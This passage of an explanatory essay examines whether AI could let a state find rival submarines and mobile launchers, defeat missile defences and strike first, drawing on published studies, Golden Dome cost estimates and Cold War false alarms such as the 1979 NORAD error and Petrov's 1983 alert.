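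The longer a hunter searches a bastion, the more likely it is to find its target, but also to be found. If the defender's sensors find intruders three times as fast as the intruders find their targets, the defender will find the intruder first 75 per cent of the time. Stefanick expects AI to help the defender more, because fixed sensors in home waters can record the local background for years, which gives software much more to learn from. The defender can also draw hunters away with decoys, such as a loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine. Russia has advertised an underwater drone, the Surrogat-V, that imitates a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 km.

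Experts disagree most about China's submarines. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* judges that they would probably not survive, because the Type 094 is about a hundred times noisier than American and Russian submarines. Stefanick cites a retired US naval intelligence officer who testified in 2018 that China's submarines were not loud enough for the United States to be sure of finding them once a crisis began. Both could be right if the United States follows each submarine from port in peacetime. But that would occupy attack submarines it would need elsewhere in a war over Taiwan, and it had only 50 in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. CSIS also calculates that even China's newest submarine missile cannot reach most of the United States from the defended waters near China's coast, so a Chinese submarine that stays hidden there deters less than an American one.

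### Detecting, identifying and tracking a launcher

A mobile launcher is easier to see than a submarine but harder to tell apart from its surroundings. An attacker has to detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, and track it until a weapon arrives.

Imaging satellites have become much cheaper and sharper. According to Fetter and Sankaran, French satellites of the late 1980s cost $200 million each and showed detail down to 10 metres, while present commercial ones cost less than $5 million and show detail down to half a metre. But cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together for only about 30 per cent of the hours over land. Using hourly weather data for 2021, Fetter and Sankaran found that a satellite could have seen four US submarine and bomber bases simultaneously for 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. Continuous tracking therefore depends on radar, which works at night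 and through cloud.

AI is most useful for identification, because there are too many images for people to examine. Image-recognition software outperforms people on many benchmarks, but even a small error rate is a problem when the target is rare. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 200,000 heavy lorries. Software that recognises 99 per cent of the launchers and mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher will flag 99 launchers and 200 lorries, so about two-thirds of the vehicles it flags will be lorries.

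Looking again from other angles would remove many of these errors, unless the launchers have been built to look like lorries. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile and launcher that fitted inside a vehicle outwardly identical to a common articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran say that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries.

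Tracking is difficult because a sighting soon goes out of date. A launcher that goes unseen for 20 minutes while driving at 30 km/h may be anywhere within 10 km of its last known position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 40 minutes, the area is about 1,257 square kilometres, because doubling the time quadruples the area. Launchers mostly keep to roads, so the actual search area is smaller.

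The launcher can also keep moving while the attacker's missile is in flight, which takes 20 to 40 minutes for long-range ballistic missiles. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new target information after launch, partly because an enemy might interfere with the communication link. The attacker would therefore have to bombard everywhere the launcher could have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes several to a dozen warheads if the launcher is confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can choose between roads or leave them. Attacking 100 launchers with 36 warheads each would take 3,600 warheads, about twice as many as the United States has deployed.

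### Radar satellites and the gaps between them

MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, modelled the contest between radar satellites and mobile launchers. He designed sets of satellites and ran repeated random trials to see how often they would detect a launcher. He then modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's location grows between sightings, and how many weapons it would take to cover the uncertain area. He found that tracking a rival's launchers well enough to attack them would require 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Even then, the rival could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available.

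Some of these countermeasures are just habits. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so crews can drive when none is overhead and hide before the next one arrives. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* explains that the attacker loses the launcher in the first gap and cannot find it again while it stays hidden, so the area to search grows with each further gap. After three 20-minute gaps at 30 km/h, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 km of where it was last seen, an area of more than 2,800 square kilometres. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, concludes that simple habits like these are enough to protect mobile missiles today, and that earlier studies assumed crews would operate them badly.

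The proposal mainly disputes Lieber and Press's article *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). The 21 radar satellites they examined left regular gaps in coverage of tens of minutes, which the proposal argues is long enough to lose track of a launcher. It also points out that a disarming strike requires the attacker to track every launcher at once, for days or weeks, in all weather.

Fetter and Sankaran take the possibility of tracking more seriously because satellites have become much cheaper. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that additional radar satellites would cost about $1 billion each, while the Finnish company ICEYE now builds small ones for $5–10 million. But an ICEYE satellite scans roughly a hundredth of the area, so matching one large satellite would take about 100 small ones, costing $0.5–1 billion in total. The cost of radar per area scanned has therefore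 not fallen dramatically. The advantage of using many small satellites is that they leave shorter gaps in coverage.

Cost may not protect launchers for long. If AI made military hardware ten times cheaper, as Pimpale predicts, MacDonald's figure of a few hundred billion dollars would fall to a few tens of billions, which the United States could afford. The launchers' survival would then depend on decoys, jammers, disguise and shelters. Fetter and Sankaran think a capable state should be able to defeat tracking with such methods, but they are unsure whether governments will trust these methods enough not to build more nuclear weapons as well. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed US radar system could keep track of China's DF-31 missiles if China took simple precautions, but he couldn't guarantee the missiles' survival because the US arsenal was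 so large.

CSIS looks at how Chinese launcher crews are likely to act, whereas MacDonald shows what crews are able to do. The CSIS calculation builds on a 2020 model by Wu Riqiang, which assumes that China would move its launchers to underground sites in a crisis. The United States could detect the launchers during the move, and their peacetime garrisons are easy targets. CSIS estimates that even a much larger Chinese force on high alert in the 2030s might be left with at most 22 mobile launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads.

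China could improve those odds by dispersing its launchers earlier and hiding them better. But satellites can detect preparations for dispersal, and Fetter and Sankaran warn that if a rival already believed war was imminent, it might attack before the launchers dispersed.

### The launcher hunts of 1991 and 2025

Real hunts for launchers have produced very different results. The failed 1991 hunt for the launchers of Iraq's short-range Scud ballistic missiles has shaped much of the later writing on the subject, perhaps too much. CSIS cites the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who argue that the intelligence available and the stakes in that hunt were very different from those in an attack on nuclear forces. A state planning a disarming strike might study its rival's launchers for years beforehand.

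Israel had made that kind of preparation before it attacked Iran in 2025. Its intelligence services had infiltrated the Iranian military and smuggled attack drones into the country. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, and the next waves only tens. The result fits the view in FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) that major powers are getting better at destroying moving targets.

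The figure of 120 launchers comes from Israel, and aircrews in 1991 also claimed many launcher kills that nobody could later confirm. The fall in Iranian fire is better evidence, although blocked storage sites could explain part of it. Even if Israel's figure is right, about 240 launchers survived and Iran kept firing. Israel could tolerate that because the missiles carried conventional warheads. Against a nuclear-armed state, a campaign that left two-thirds of the launchers intact would be a catastrophic failure.

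The Iranian case is also a poor guide to China or Russia because an attacker might not control the air there. Aircraft and drones can wait over an area for a launcher to appear only if air defences do not shoot them down first. CSIS doubts that the United States could count on air superiority in a war with China, and says such a war might already have used up many of its long-range cruise missiles. The 2025 campaign therefore overstates what a well-prepared attacker could do to a large country with working air defences, although the 1991 hunt probably understates what such an attacker could do now.

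### Secret sensors and untested defences

All these studies rely on public information. Stefanick had to submit his article to the US Defense Department for review before publication, so it could not disclose the classified performance of American sonar even if he knew it. Less is public about China, which is why Horowitz (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, calls his conclusions about China's undersea drones and its "Transparent Oceans" surveillance programme tentative. Public information can understate what navies are able to do. During the Cold War, the US Navy followed Soviet submarines far more successfully than an outsider could have known at the time.

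A survey of known technologies also cannot assess a sensing method that nobody has thought of. Physics rules out many possibilities. For example, no invention will make seawater transparent to radar. But Stefanick advises the United States to keep testing new combinations of sensors and physical effects in case it has missed one, and AI could speed up that search.

The hardest thing to predict is how well each side would adapt. States may not use all their decoys, jammers and disguises in peacetime exercises, because a rival would learn from watching. An attacker therefore cannot know whether its software would recognise a launcher in a real war. The defender cannot be sure its decoys would work either, because a decoy that fools its own analysts might not fool a rival's AI.

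Winter-Levy's worry about advances that rivals fail to notice applies especially to submarines. The only improvement in detection that Sanchez considers realistic is better passive sonar software, which a navy could install without any outward sign.

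## Technical studies of missile defence and of a complete first strike

The more surviving missiles an attacker can shoot down, the less thorough its disarming first strike has to be. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, estimate that the US has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seven decades. No US system has yet shown that it can stop even one long-range missile or warhead under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack.

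### Why long-range missiles are hard to intercept

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument about AI leads, explains how the difficulty of intercepting a missile changes during its flight. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the burning engine makes the missile bright, and the missile has not yet released its warheads or any decoys. But the interceptor has to be close by, and the launch usually happens deep inside enemy territory or far out at sea.

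In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for about 20 minutes. This gives one interceptor site time to protect a very large area, but light decoys follow the same path as heavy warheads because there is no air to slow them. The atmosphere slows the decoys more than the warheads in the terminal phase, which separates them, but by then less than 30 seconds remain. Each terminal defence site protects only a small area, so a country would need many.

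The present US defence against long-range missiles consists of 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which cost about $70 million each at 2011 prices. Each releases a "kill vehicle" that destroys a warhead in midcourse by colliding with it. Pimpale gives each interceptor a 55 per cent chance of success, close to the share of intercept tests that have succeeded since 1999. Those tests were planned, so the figure may be too high for a real attack.

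If each shot is independent, four interceptors have a 96 per cent chance of stopping one warhead. But 44 interceptors allow four shots at only 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is 63 per cent. According to Lamb and Grego, a single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads. A defence that cannot distinguish a warhead from nine decoys needs ten times as many interceptors, and Lamb and Grego expect a major attack to include dozens of decoys.

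China has no known nationwide missile defence, and Russia's protects only Moscow.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025. His order covered all kinds of missile attack, including those by Russia and China. The current priorities are much narrower. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, named two priorities in September, defending against a surprise strike on US leaders and against an attack by a "rogue nation". He plans to link existing defences by 2028 and add new technologies, such as lasers, by 2035.

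The most ambitious part of Golden Dome is a layer of orbiting interceptors that would hit missiles in the boost phase. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests of components, and flight tests will begin in 2027. The Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion in one-time money for 2027, but a Senate spending bill released in November would provide $9.4 billion and require an independent cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

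Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that broadly meets the president's order. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that Guetlein told lawmakers outside groups take the price of an old system and multiply it. But the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on its design, so outsiders cannot check his figure. It is probably lower partly because it covers a smaller system and a shorter period.

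TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the budget office's reasoning. Satellites in low orbit cannot stay above one place, so only a few are within reach of a given launch site at any moment. To have 20 in range, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles, the United States would need 7,800 in orbit. Each would cost $22 million and last about five years, so keeping the constellation at full strength for 20 years would take about 30,000 satellites and $743 billion. Russia or China could still overwhelm the whole system with the missiles they have now.

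AI could improve the command system and the links that pass data from sensors to weapons, which were the focus of the first large Golden Dome tests (DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026)). It might also get better at telling warheads from decoys and could help engineers design cheaper interceptors. It cannot lengthen the boost phase or keep a satellite in low orbit over one place. Cheaper rockets would not reduce the cost of the orbital layer much, because the budget office already assumes low launch prices and launches make up less than 5 per cent of that cost.

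### The odds of a perfect strike

Suppose an attacker has to find five submarines, destroy 100 mobile launchers and intercept 20 surviving warheads. Even if it is very good at each task, it is unlikely to complete all of them without a single failure. The table compares two extremes. In one, each failure is independent of the others. In the other, all the failures in a table row share one cause, so the attacker either succeeds completely or fails completely.

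| Task | Chance of success per target | Chance of complete success, independent failures | Chance of complete success, one shared cause | Result if the shared cause occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find 5 submarines | 90% | 59% | 90% | All 5 escape |
| Destroy 100 launchers | 99% | 37% | 99% | All 100 survive |
| Intercept 20 warheads | 90% | 12% | 90% | All 20 arrive |

The independent figures are the chance for one target raised to the power of the number of targets, so a 0.9 chance for each of five submarines gives 0.9⁵, or 0.59.

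Failures could realistically share a cause. One new disguise could fool the software that identifies launchers everywhere, or one sensor error could mislead every interceptor. Shared causes make a perfect strike more likely, but they also make the failures much worse. The chance that all five submarines escape is one in 100,000 if failures are independent and one in ten if they share a cause. An attacker that cares most about avoiding total disaster should fear a shared failure more than a few scattered misses.

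Shared causes of failure also reduce the value of extra shots. Two interceptors that each work 90 per cent of the time and fail independently will stop a warhead 99 per cent of the time, but if both rely on the same faulty sensor data, the second adds nothing. The most dangerous shared cause is warning, because a rival that learned of the plan could send its submarines to sea, disperse its launchers and prepare its silo missiles for launch, which would lower the attacker's odds on every task.

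Missile defence improves the odds, but it has to be extraordinarily good. Suppose each of the five submarines carries 100 warheads, each of the 100 launchers carries one, and the attacker has already destroyed every silo. With independent failures and unlimited interceptors, the chance that no warhead lands is:

| Share of warheads intercepted | Chance that none lands |
|---|---|
| No defence | 22% |
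| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 71% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

The submarines account for most of the remaining risk. A defence that stops 99 per cent of warheads still lets through an average of one from each submarine the attacker misses.

### The case for a surprise attack in peacetime

Pimpale's longer analysis is the most detailed argument that AI could end nuclear deterrence. Its scenario is set between 2032 and 2038, when either the United States or China has a clear lead. The AI does most programming and routine office work and lets engineers work much faster, but it need not be superintelligent.

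The attack comes without warning in peacetime, when most of the victim's weapons are in known places: silos, ports, airfields, and the garrisons where mobile launchers are parked. Only a few submarines are hidden at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the victim's coast, or weapons already in orbit, hit inland targets in under 10 minutes. Pimpale thinks leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response, and that cyberattacks or strikes on the leaders themselves could delay them further. If surprise lets the attacker destroy every launcher in its garrison and only two submarines are at sea, the chance that no warhead gets through a defence that stops 99 per cent of them rises from 71 to 88 per cent.

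More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which Pimpale says might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Leaders might then be more willing to consider the attack, though it would be no more likely to work. His essay for AI Frontiers, the source of the tenfold cost forecast, also describes radar and laser satellites that would find the submarines, and underwater drones that would follow them. Stefanick, Sanchez, and Fetter and Sankaran give strong reasons to doubt this part.

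The plan depends on cheap interceptors. Pimpale expects AI to help cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million, with each carrying dozens of kill vehicles. He thinks such a force could very probably handle 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. He also proposes putting 100,000 interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion. He estimates that going from a sufficient AI lead to a working capability would take two to five years.

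Pimpale prices the orbital layer at about $200,000 per interceptor including launch, less than a hundredth of the budget office's figure. Wilkins (2026), in *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*, reports an American Enterprise Institute estimate of up to $6 trillion for 85,400 interceptors. That is 300 times Pimpale's total, for slightly fewer interceptors, although it covers a longer period. The tenfold fall in hardware costs that he predicts would close only a small part of this gap.

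Even at his own prices, the orbital layer does not give the attacker the cost advantage his argument needs. He assumes that each additional missile fired from the same place requires another 10,000 interceptors, because each interceptor works only once and few are in range. At $200,000 each, that is $2 billion to counter one more missile, which a rival could surely build for less. The budget office's ratio of 780 interceptors per missile would lower the cost to about $160 million. But the American Physical Society, also cited by Wilkins, thinks a modern solid-fuel missile may require at least 1,600.

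Ground-based interceptors are the more plausible route. At $3 million each, plus a share of a $21 million silo, they might well cost less than the warheads they stop. But they work in midcourse, where they have to tell warheads from decoys. Pimpale suggests using lasers in orbit to fire a pulse at each object. The pulse would vaporise a little of the surface, and the vapour would push a light decoy off course but barely move a heavy warhead. Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme of the 1980s studied directed-energy weapons for this purpose but never put one into production. An AI-enabled defence that could identify decoys could succeed without a huge orbital constellation, but it would probably fail otherwise.

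### How the rival could respond

The plan needs surprise, but missile defence is difficult to build in secret. Pimpale expects construction to take three to five years and says interceptors in orbit would be hard to disguise. A rival that saw them going up would stop leaving its launchers in their garrisons. Pimpale thinks a leader in AI could stay ahead by responding to each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent the next. This is plausible for software, but much less so for a countermeasure that needs no invention, such as keeping more submarines at sea.

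The rival can also build more weapons. In the example above, increasing the launchers from 100 to 200 would cut the chance of destroying them all from 37 to 13 per cent. The Soviet Union defeated an American defence in roughly this way. When engineers were designing the Nike Zeus interceptor in the late 1950s, US planners expected to face a few dozen Soviet missiles, but by the mid-1960s there were hundreds. The United States scaled back its plans until only a defence of missile silos remained, and Congress voted to end it in 1975, the year it became fully operational. Pimpale replies that AI would make such a race cheaper for the leader each year. That holds only if AI lowers the cost of interceptors far more than the rival's own AI lowers the cost of missiles.

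The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* assumes very powerful AI but doubts that an attacker could be certain enough to strike. It points out that an attacker that knew only roughly where the submarines were would have to use many warheads on each patch of ocean. A rival could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, using stealth bombers, nuclear torpedoes aimed at coastal cities, or smuggled bombs like those Fearon describes. Because nuclear torpedoes can reach only the coast, Pimpale thinks sonar and ordinary torpedoes could stop them. He offers less of a defence against smuggled bombs, which would also be among the most dangerous responses because a government might lose control of a weapon hidden abroad.

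The attacker also faces Fearon's problem that a disarming strike happens only once. The attacker can test an interceptor against a dummy warhead and practise following one submarine at a time, but it cannot rehearse the whole operation to find shared causes of failure. AI simulations would help only with the causes their designers had thought to include.

These replies are strongest for China. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could use the time that deterrence gives it to protect its forces. Russia has a far larger arsenal but little AI, so the essay predicts that it will fall behind economically until its nuclear weapons are almost its only source of influence. This prediction is speculative because it assumes that economies elsewhere will grow explosively and that no one, including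 China, will share advanced AI with Russia. States with small arsenals are the most exposed to a disarming strike.

### Fast research and slow weapons

A state can protect its weapons only if it notices new threats in time to respond. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) describes defence planning as relying on two clocks, one for the development of weapons and one for the progress of science. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, the next American ballistic-missile submarine, formally began in 2020. The navy expects to finish it in 2031 and to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even a modest change to an existing warhead typically takes a decade.

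In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made the equivalent of a century's progress at the old rate. Before the last of the 12 planned Columbia submarines first went to sea, the field would be 50 years beyond the level once expected at the end of the submarine's life.

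Other sciences have seen jumps of this kind. Generous and colleagues calculate that, at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, researchers would have taken until the 2070s to predict the shapes of the most complex proteins as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold does. But they chose their examples from AI's successes. Protein researchers had a large public collection of known structures to train on and an accurate way to check the answers, but recordings of modern ballistic-missile submarines are scarce and secret, and testing a new sensor means taking it to sea.

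The tenfold figure is an illustration, not a forecast, and Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. The two papers are not independent, since Jason Pruet is an author of both. Their point about planning still holds, because a navy that buys a submarine to last 40 years has to assume what sensors will be able to do over that time, and AI has made that harder to predict.

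The attacker would also face a long delay, because it would have to build interceptors and satellites as well as design them. Better sonar software would avoid most of that delay, so software research threatens long-lived weapons more than research that leads to new hardware does.

Generous and colleagues doubt that modifying existing US weapons would be enough. They would prepare many different ways to retaliate, including some the United States has developed but never deployed, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They accept that this could start an arms race. A cheaper precaution would be to design submarines and launchers so that crews can replace sensors, decoys and software without rebuilding the whole vessel or launcher.

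### How large, secret and fast a lead would have to be

A decisive lead would have to be very large. At the budget office's prices, each additional missile launched at the same moment from the same area would require about $17 billion of interceptors in orbit. If the missile cost $100 million, interceptors would have to become about 170 times cheaper for the defender to match each new missile at equal cost. Otherwise, the leading state would need a technical breakthrough, such as a reliable way to tell warheads from decoys, as well as a way to find almost every submarine at sea. A much smaller lead might be enough against an arsenal as small as North Korea's.

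An attacker would also have to keep its lead at least partly hidden. An alarmed rival can disperse its launchers within days, so the attacker would lose the advantage of surprise however fast it could plausibly build. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise weapons in orbit as, for example, a data centre. Disguise might be unnecessary, because a state could openly build a missile defence for limited purposes, let rivals conclude that it was too weak to threaten them, and then greatly improve it with new software.

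Golden Dome's schedule runs for ten years from the president's order to the second stage, and by November 2026 its main difficulty was getting money from Congress, which better engineering would not solve. To finish in Pimpale's two to five years, a state would have to move two to five times as fast while building far more. How fast its lead would have to grow also depends on what the rival does. If China built warheads as fast as the US projection for 2030 implies, it could add about 375 to 475 in five years, and the attacker would have to destroy or intercept those as well.

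## The record of false alarms and the minutes leaders have

A state that is ready to launch on warning could start a nuclear war because of a false alarm. American and Soviet warning systems have produced many false alarms, and people caught the error each time. Those cases help show where AI would make early warning safer and where it would not.

### From launch to decision

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, describes the American warning sequence of the time. Infrared satellites detect the missiles' burning motors shortly after launch, and ground radars pick up the missiles several minutes later. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physics, so something that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause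 one in the other. Duty officers at four command posts discuss any suspicious report. If they cannot dismiss it, they bring in more senior officers and finally the president.

The satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the main radars about 15, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A president who waited for the radars and then took seven minutes to decide would leave about eight minutes for the order to reach the crews and the missiles to launch.

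A missile fired from a submarine near the coast leaves leaders almost no time to respond. On 3 October 1979, a US radar mistook a falling rocket body for such a missile, and the Pentagon telephoned Brzezinski's military assistant, Colonel William Odom, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Submarine missiles could also destroy many of the radars and command posts that the United States would need to track the land-based missiles coming behind them.

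The Soviet Union reduced this time pressure by planning to retaliate only after an attack had hit. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. After a serious alarm, leaders could issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch any missiles. They would then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Russian doctrine has explicitly mentioned launch on warning since 2020, though Podvig suspects that the basic procedure has not changed.

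How long a leader can wait therefore depends on how much of the force would survive an attack. If AI makes launchers easier to find, leaders will have less time to decide, even if AI doesn't change the warning system.

### The American computer errors of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD had been testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation crossed into the live display in a way that engineers could not reproduce. Newspapers wrongly reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake.

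On 9 November 1979, a display falsely showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House memos, includes an account by the defence secretary, Harold Brown. Within 60 seconds, officers had noticed that the radars were working normally but detected no missiles, and that the satellites showed no launches. Brown wrote that officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. In either case, a real submarine missile might have landed before officers reached that judgment. Ten fighters took off during the alarm, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president.

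An automated system assessing the warning from the NORAD display alone would have done worse than the officers, because the false data came from software written to look like an attack. If it had been trained on the same simulations, it might have been unusually confident that the attack was real. A system connected directly to the satellites and radars could have found in seconds that their data contradicted the display.

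The next serious error, a cruder one, came at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The command's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

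Officers rejected the warning because no sensor had reported a missile, the command posts were receiving different numbers, and the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that rejecting it took two to three minutes. The precautions took longer to stop. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

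A failing 46-cent chip apparently caused the false alarm. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. The error returned on 6 June, when engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault.

Automation would clearly have done better here. NORAD staff could not see what their system was sending to the other command posts. A simple program, without AI, that compared outgoing messages with the original data would have caught the error at once. NORAD installed such a check afterwards.

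Hart and Goldwater also asked whether officers would have recognised a real attack that came after a spell of erratic data. Software that assesses warnings would have the same problem. If it learned to treat erratic data as a malfunction, it might classify a real attack as a false alarm, and if every command post used the same software, they would all make that mistake at once.

### The Soviet satellite alarm and the Norwegian rocket

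On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer processing satellite data reported a missile launch from the United States, and several more a few minutes later. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But the satellite picture did not confirm the launches, and Petrov reported the alarm as false. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with about five missiles, and he did not fully trust a system that had entered service only the year before. According to RFE/RL, ground radars did not confirm the launches either. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

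*What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) gives the familiar account that Petrov saved the world by not reporting an attack. Podvig considers the danger somewhat exaggerated. He thinks the alarm went up the chain automatically, followed by Petrov's assessment, and that senior officers would probably have recognised the error without him. At most, he thinks, they would probably have sought the preliminary command.

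In this case an automated system did assess the evidence, and it was wrong. A modern image classifier might have correctly detected no missiles in the picture, unless the strange lighting caused the same error. Petrov's argument about numbers is harder to automate safely. Engineers could write a rule that dismisses any warning of only five missiles, but a real attacker might fire only a few, aimed at the country's leaders.

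The Norwegian rocket incident of 25 January 1995 was a different kind of error, because the radar data were accurate. Scientists had launched a Black Brant XII, a four-stage rocket 21 metres long, to study the northern lights. It flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 km. A Russian radar near Olenegorsk detected it, and the warning system apparently generated an alarm.

Norway had notified Moscow of the launch in advance. A Russian Foreign Ministry official said his ministry had passed the notice to the Defence Ministry on 28 and 30 December, according to The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*. Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar operators. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005), which he runs, also raised the possibility that they had the notice but did not realise this rocket would be much larger than any of the more than 600 launched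 from the site before.

Better image or radar analysis would not have helped much, since the rocket was real and unusually large. A program that matched radar tracks against launch notices could have quickly identified it as harmless, but only if someone had entered the notice with the right details. Without the notice, software trained on the site's earlier, smaller rockets would probably have flagged this one as a threat.

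In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. About 30 command centres received it, and all but one recognised it as a mistake and did not obey. A fully automated chain of command would probably have obeyed everywhere. But the same scepticism could have delayed a genuine order, which is why military planners are tempted to remove it.

### What an alarm means

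What a warning means depends on how likely an attack was before the warning came. Suppose that a system never misses an attack. If p is the chance of an attack on a given day and f is the chance of a false alarm, the chance that an alarm means an attack is approximately

p/(p + f)

If a warning system gives one false alarm in 1,000 days, and the chance of an attack on any day in peacetime is 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 days would bring about 100 false alarms and one attack. An alarm would be real about 1 per cent of the time. If a crisis raised the daily chance of an attack to 1 in 100, the same number of days would bring about 1,000 attacks and still about 100 false alarms, so an alarm would be real about 91 per cent of the time.

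The first two rows below show this example and a system with a tenth as many false alarms. The other two use the same attack probabilities with Hart and Goldwater's counts of American alarms from January 1979 to June 1980. In those 18 months officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. Four alarms went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. None reached the final stage, which brings in the president.

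| Alarm | How often it was false | Chance of a real attack, peacetime | Chance of a real attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example system | Once in 1,000 days | 1% | 91% |
| Example with a tenth of the false alarms | Once in 10,000 days | 9% | 99% |
| US conference on a possible threat | Once in 4 days | 0.004% | 4% |
| US threat assessment conference | Once in 137 days | 0.1% | 58% |

Nobody knows the true probability of an attack, so the percentages only illustrate how the calculation works. Still, filtering out false alarms seems to have limited value by itself. Even after a tenfold improvement, which would be a major engineering achievement, about ten out of eleven peacetime alarms would be false. In the crisis, a leader who launched on an alarm from the original system would start a nuclear war by mistake about one time in eleven.

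An independent second sensor helps more. Suppose it detects 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of false alarms. If it detects nothing during the crisis, the chance that the original alarm is real falls from 91 to about 9 per cent. If it confirms an alarm in peacetime, the chance rises from 1 to about 50 per cent. Checks of this kind exposed the American errors. A second sensor, like a second interceptor, adds little if it can fail for the same reason as the first, such as an error in a shared AI system.

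Errors in judging the political situation matter as much as errors in the warning sensors. If an AI system that analyses intelligence wrongly persuaded leaders that the daily chance of an attack had risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, they would read a routine false alarm as a probable attack, even if the sensors were as reliable as before.

### More time or less

AI could give leaders more time by comparing sensor data faster. In November 1979, officers noticed contradictions within a minute but needed at least another five minutes to reach an official conclusion. Software that assembled the evidence in seconds could have given leaders most of those minutes. The extra time would be useful if the missile were launched from land, and could be most of the time available if it were launched from a submarine. Messmer thinks leaders could use such extra time to de-escalate.

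This gain is limited because software cannot slow a missile or let a radar detect one beyond the horizon. A leader who wants radar confirmation of a land-based attack will still have to wait for it.

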